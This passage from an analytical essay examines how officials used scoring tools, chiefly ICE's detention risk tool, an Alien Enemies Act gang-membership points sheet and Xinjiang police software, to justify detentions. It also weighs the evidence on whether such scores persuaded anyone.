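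The tool's rules were secret until Evans and Koulish published records in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) they had obtained through information requests and a lawsuit. The tool added points for things such as convictions and subtracted them for things such as living with close family. It rated each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high. It then recommended release, detention with the option of a bond, detention without one, or a decision by a supervisor. A supervisor made the final decision in every case, but had to write an explanation when overriding the tool.

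Supervisors initially overrode the tool frequently. In February 2013 they did so in 25 per cent of cases, often because local offices refused to offer bonds to people with a drink-driving record. In January 2014, ICE headquarters changed the scoring and told field offices that the new version would better match the decisions officers were making, so supervisors would need to override it less often. The highest score that counted as a low danger to the public fell from 4 points to 3, and the lowest score that counted as a high danger fell from 12 to 9. One recent conviction for possessing drugs was now enough to classify someone as a medium danger.

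The 2014 revision also made the tool recommend release for more people with community ties and no criminal record, because supervisors were already releasing such people. This looks more like an attempt to match the tool's recommendations to its users' decisions than a plot to excuse detention. But Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the choice of risk factors and received none. The records showed that ICE had changed the scores to match supervisors' decisions, without evidence that people the tool had rated low-risk were going on to commit crimes.

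A tool adjusted in this way cannot reveal its users' errors. The adjustment can also make the number of overrides a misleading measure of deference. If supervisors had overridden the tool in 10 per cent of cases the following year, they would have seemed to trust it more, although it had been changed to match their decisions.

ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015, when it adjusted the tool to match President Obama's enforcement priorities. In estimating whether a person would abscond, the tool now gave more weight to their date of entry into the country than to family ties or a stable address. It had therefore already moved away from measuring risk before the change that made it notorious.

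That change came in June 2017. President Trump had signed an order for stricter enforcement in January, and in February ICE had told its officers to grant release "sparingly". On 6 June, ICE emailed its field offices that the tool would no longer recommend release. The NYCLU's *Petitioners' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce* (2020), a court brief from civil liberties lawyers representing detainees, quotes the email's statement that all the tool's recommendations "will now be compliant" with the president's orders. This is unusually direct evidence, because the policy came more than four months before the new version of the tool and ICE stated that it had made the change to match the policy.

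The brief also describes a less visible change to the scores. Until June 2017, unlawful entry into the country before 2014 added no points. Afterwards it appears to have added 14, and a total of 10 put a person in the high-risk category. A woman who had entered unlawfully in 2005 and lived quietly in Queens ever since would have moved into that category, though nothing about her had changed. The lawyers inferred this from a scoring table that ICE had handed over, so it is less certain than the removal of the release option, which ICE did not dispute.

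### Whether the score still mattered in New York

*Velesaca v. Wolf*, a 2020 case about ICE's New York office, exposed these changes. The detainees' lawyers argued that the office had almost entirely stopped releasing people, whatever their circumstances. In his May 2020 opinion, federal judge Alvin Hellerstein relied on an analysis of ICE's records by David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford.

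| New York cases | Released | Bond set | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 16% | 13% | 71% |
| All, 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | Under 2% | Under 0.1% | 98% |
| Low on both risks, January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 40% | 7% | 53% |
| Low on both risks, 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 3% | 1% | 96% |

Before June 2017, the office detained low-risk people 18 percentage points less often than it detained people in general. Afterwards, the gap was about two points. This is only a rough version of the influence measure, because the general figure includes low-risk people, but it gives little sign that the score still affected who went free. The tool could still refer a case to a supervisor instead of recommending detention, but according to the complaint, which the ACLU helped bring, supervisors in New York almost always chose detention in those cases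 too.

ICE denied having a no-release policy and argued that officers considered each person individually, using the tool as part of that process. It also noted that 2,108 of the 2,477 people the office arrested in the 2019 fiscal year had convictions or pending charges. Hellerstein replied that ICE had not claimed this share rose sharply around 2017, so the share could not explain a sharp fall in releases. He found that the agency could not credibly dispute what its own data showed. This was a preliminary finding about what the detainees were likely to prove, and the two sides settled in 2022 before trial.

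The figures do not show whether the altered tool was a cover for decisions that officers would have made anyway or served as an order from headquarters. An officer who wanted to release someone after June 2017 could not point to a recommendation in favour, and if the tool recommended detention he had to put his disagreement in writing. Fear of blame could then have changed his decision. If it did, the tool caused some detentions, but because it signalled what officers' superiors wanted rather than because it informed them about risk.

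The Intercept (2020) reported that the New York office had departed from the tool's recommendation less than 1 per cent of the time since 2017. Officers had freely overridden earlier recommendations that they disliked, so the near-perfect agreement probably shows that the tool now recommended what they wanted, rather than extreme automation bias.

Later figures also suggest that the officers needed little pressure to detain people. Joe Biden revoked Trump's enforcement order, which the tool had been changed to match, on his first day as president in January 2021. Yet from March 2022 to February 2025, nearly all of it under Biden, the New York office still released only 0.8 per cent of people and set a bond for another 0.4 per cent, Newsday reports. Hellerstein ruled that the office was violating the settlement. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*,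 the court ordered ICE to agree on a plan for complying and extended the monitoring by a day for each day that ICE took to comply.

In a second article, *Punishing with Impunity*, Koulish and Evans (2021) conclude that ICE used the tool to legitimise detention instead of limiting it. There is strong evidence, at least in New York, that the tool stopped limiting detention. Whether it made detention look legitimate depends on who saw the tool, and few people outside ICE did.

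### A points sheet for alleged gang members

Officials can produce a convenient score without software. In February 2025, the US government designated Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, as a foreign terrorist organisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025). Trump then invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, a wartime law, and declared that the gang was carrying out an invasion. On 15 March, the government used the law to fly 137 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador.

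Officers decided who belonged to the gang by filling in a form by hand. The Justice Department's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025), dated the day before the flights, includes a sheet listing 20 kinds of evidence, each worth between 2 and 10 points. A conviction for gang-related activity counts for 10 and a tattoo denoting membership for 4. A Venezuelan aged 14 or over who scores at least 8 and is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident is normally "validated" as a member. Officers may also validate someone who scores 6 or 7, after consulting a supervisor and ICE's lawyers.

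A man can reach 8 points through social contact alone. Exchanging text messages with a known gang member gives him 6, and appearing in group photographs with two known members adds 2. He may be a member, or he may have a cousin who is one and have been photographed at the cousin's birthday party.

Adding up the points also makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Suppose a man posts a photograph of himself beside two known members, making one of the gang's hand signs and wearing clothes associated with it. An officer could award 10 points for that one photograph: 2 for the post, 2 for the hand sign, 2 for appearing with the members and 4 for the clothes. As a partial safeguard, officers must consult a supervisor and a lawyer if every point comes from symbols and associations. But text messages belong to another category, so a single message to a gang member would remove that requirement.

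The sheet treats high and low scores differently. Eight points normally establish membership, but a footnote states that 5 or fewer "is not a finding" that the person is not an alien enemy, and officers can reopen the question if new information appears. This is defensible as law, because failing to prove something does not prove the opposite, but it is lopsided as reasoning about evidence. If a high score is good evidence of membership, a low one has to be good evidence against it. For example, if 50 of 100 suspects are members, and 40 members and 10 non-members score 8 or more, then 80 per cent of the high scorers are members, compared with only 20 per cent of the low scorers.

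The sheet is a less clear case than the detention tool under the four tests. The government had decided to remove gang members before it issued the sheet, which is normal, since an agency needs a policy before it can write instructions for it. The guidance let officers arrest someone on a reasonable belief and complete the sheet afterwards, but they had to complete it before removal. The men on the flights were already in custody when the guidance took effect, so officials probably suspected most of them before anyone added up their points.

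A low score could in principle have made a great difference to one of these men, because it directed officers towards ordinary deportation proceedings, in which he would normally see an immigration judge, instead of removal without a hearing. To find out whether that happened, a researcher would need the completed forms, not just the blank one, including those for people who scored 5 or less, and a record of what happened to each person. If officers rarely gave anyone a low score, or kept returning to low scorers until they found more points, the sheet was a formality.

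### Flags in Xinjiang

Police software in Xinjiang, in western China, shows how an output can help decide who is detained without affecting how many people are. Since 2017 the Chinese government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims there. The police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, phones, cameras and officials' home visits, and sends local officers the names of people to investigate. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that officials used to enter data into the system, and found that they were collecting information on lawful behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door.

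The organisation later analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The listed reasons for detention included repeatedly switching off a phone and being flagged by the platform. A flag in such a file may have led to the detention, or an officer may have added it later as a reason.

Other leaked papers suggest that the flags often came before the decisions. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a police bulletin about one week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the government called education and training, and placed 706 under criminal detention. These two groups made up about 67 per cent of those flagged, so a flag did not automatically lead to detention. The influence measure would also require the rate for people the platform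 did not flag, which the bulletin does not give.

Quotas make it harder to tell how far the software caused the detentions. Local officials told Radio Free Asia that their superiors had set numbers for them to detain. Suppose officials in a village of 1,000 people have orders to detain 100. If the platform flags 150, the flags help determine who is detained. If it flags only 50, officials have to find another 50. The software may therefore have been decisive for a woman who was listed because she had phoned her sister abroad, but irrelevant to the size of the campaign. A flag in each file could also make a quota look like a series of separate findings about individuals.

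The same distinction applies to other targeting systems, including Lavender. When leaders have set the scale of an operation in advance, evidence that officers followed the software's recommendations about individuals does not show that the software led anyone to begin the operation.

### Models as political instruments

People used computer models to defend their positions long before these systems existed. In *Modeling as Negotiating* (1985), the political scientists William Dutton and Kenneth Kraemer studied models that American local governments used to predict how new housing and other development would affect their budgets. They found that modelling often became a form of bargaining, in which people with different interests argued over the assumptions and worked towards figures they could all accept, rather than a way for the model's owner to win the argument.

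A model can serve a political purpose without being fraudulent. If a developer thinks 200 new houses will bring 80 schoolchildren and the town's planner expects 160, using a model makes them discuss that difference, which is more useful than trading claims about whether growth is good. Even a developer who commissioned the model to support a decision he had already taken may have to change his plans. But this happens only if his opponents can see the assumptions and run the model with their own. Town planning often allows that, whereas ICE withheld its scoring rules from the people it detained.

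In *Models, Data, and War* (1980), the US General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, criticised the Pentagon's quantitative analyses for having little reliable data from real combat behind them and depending heavily on human judgement. A model of a war in central Europe might never be checked against events, whereas a town can check its budget model within a few years.

Without that check, an analyst has wide freedom in choosing assumptions. Suppose a model of a border war has ten uncertain inputs, such as how fast tanks move in mud, and each has two values that an expert could defend. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, defensible versions of the war. If 5 per cent of them support buying the weapon a general wants, he still has about 51 to choose from, and his staff can defend every assumption in the one they present. The auditors' criticism means that an outsider who saw only the final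 run could not have ruled this out, though it does not show that generals did it.

One remedy is to demand the full set of runs. If a minister learns that 51 versions of the model favour the weapon and 973 do not, the model is informative again, even though the general commissioned it to support his case. The result still depends on who chose the ten inputs and their values, so the general's opponents need a chance to challenge those too.

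### Whether leaders need a machine at all

Leaders who have made up their minds can usually find a person to agree with them. A lawyer can write an opinion, a friendly expert can testify, and an ambitious official can draft the assessment his boss wants. The Iraq dossier, for example, involved no algorithm. If these people serve just as well, the machine is incidental in these cases, and a ban on algorithmic scores would change only how leaders publicly justify their decisions.

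The Alien Enemies Act case supports this objection, because the government did not need a points sheet to get its way. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the US intelligence agencies as a group, judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing Tren de Aragua. This contradicted a central claim in Trump's proclamation, but the government kept the policy. In May the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy, which her office described as an effort to end the politicisation of intelligence. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) describes a wider campaign of firings and revoked security clearances that is teaching intelligence officers to stay silent.

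Pressuring people is risky for an administration, because officials it dismisses can talk to journalists or testify to Congress, and their dismissal makes news. ICE changed the recommendations for every field office in the country with one software update and an email, and nobody had to resign. The email became public only through a lawsuit. Software that officials can quietly rewrite may therefore be more convenient than an expert, even if no audience finds it more convincing.

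The usual reply to the objection is that a score is harder to challenge than a person. ICE's tool partly supports this. Evans and Koulish found that ICE kept the tool's results from detainees, their lawyers and the immigration judges who reviewed their detention, so the lawyers could not challenge the scores. When the researchers first asked for the scoring rules, the Department of Homeland Security replied that it had no such records, although it had publicised the tool to Congress. Their whole effort took more than six years.

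But that difficulty came from secrecy, and agencies can keep human reasoning secret too. After Hellerstein's first order, ICE's New York office had its officers record their reasons for each detention on a worksheet. When the detainees' lawyers asked an ICE official about particular worksheets, she repeatedly answered that an officer who had written down one factor might have considered others as well. By the NYCLU's account, this made the officers' written reasons as hard to pin down as an algorithm's output.

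Once a score's rules are public, it may be easier to attack than an officer's opinion. Anyone can now see that text messages and group photographs are enough for a man to be classed as an alien enemy. A lawyer would have had much less to challenge if an experienced agent had simply sworn that he could recognise a gang member on sight. Lawyers can also use the dates, the email and the scoring tables to show when and why ICE's tool changed, whereas an expert who changes his mind under pressure may leave no record of it.

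A score is harder to challenge when the people it is used against cannot see its rules or inputs, or have no hearing in which to question them. The Justice Department's first guidance on the Alien Enemies Act allowed no hearing or judicial review. In April 2025 the Supreme Court held that the government must give people notice and a chance to challenge their removal in court, and the department amended its guidance. The form still assigned points, but people could now dispute them.

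### Who was persuaded?

There is little evidence that these outputs persuaded anyone in a position to disagree. In the clearest test, ICE cited its "computerized risk assessment tool" to Judge Hellerstein as part of its proof that officers judged each case individually. Hellerstein compared that claim with the release figures and rejected it, but he had the data and an opposing expert, which few audiences have.

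ICE never showed immigration judges the results, so the judges could not have been persuaded by them. According to the complaint, they granted bond to about 40 per cent of the detainees who eventually got a proper bond hearing. This shows that ICE's decision to detain someone had limited authority with the first independent reviewers. ICE was not necessarily wrong in those cases, because the judges heard from lawyers and saw evidence that the arresting officers may have lacked.

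It is also doubtful that the tool's scores persuaded ICE's own officers. They overrode the tool in a quarter of cases while its scores conflicted with their judgment, and almost never after the scores changed to match it. This is close to the reverse of false authority, because the officers did not follow the scores consistently until the scores changed.

The best-documented attempt to persuade the public came at a White House press briefing on 31 March 2025, after court filings had revealed the points sheet. Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, defended the removals by telling reporters that the Department of Homeland Security applied "a litany of criteria" to make sure that the people it deported were terrorists (Aspen Public Radio, 2025). She was appealing to a method rather than to an individual officer's judgement. Nobody seems to have measured whether this made listeners more confident.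 Support for the deportations would not show that it did, because many supporters wanted stricter enforcement anyway.

An experiment could separate the effect of a numerical score from the effect of attributing it to a machine. Researchers would tell one group of respondents that experienced officers had identified a man as a gang member, a second that he had scored 8 points on an official form, and a third that software had given him the same score. If the form and the software raised confidence equally, the number would explain the increase, but if only the software raised it, the machine label would. A fourth group should see how he got his 8 points, since a total may impress people until they learn what it contains.

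In Xinjiang, officials seem to have recorded the flags for their superiors, who might later ask why they had detained one person and not another, rather than to persuade outsiders. The flags appear in internal files that the government never meant to publish, and it publicly defended the camps as providing vocational training and preventing terrorism.

A machine output may not need to persuade anybody to serve as a justification. A file often has to contain a reason, and a score meets that requirement whether or not its reader believes it. At ICE, a supervisor who detained someone against the tool's advice had to explain why in writing. Changing the advice removed the need for an explanation, so a supervisor could detain a man he privately considered harmless without recording any reason of his own.
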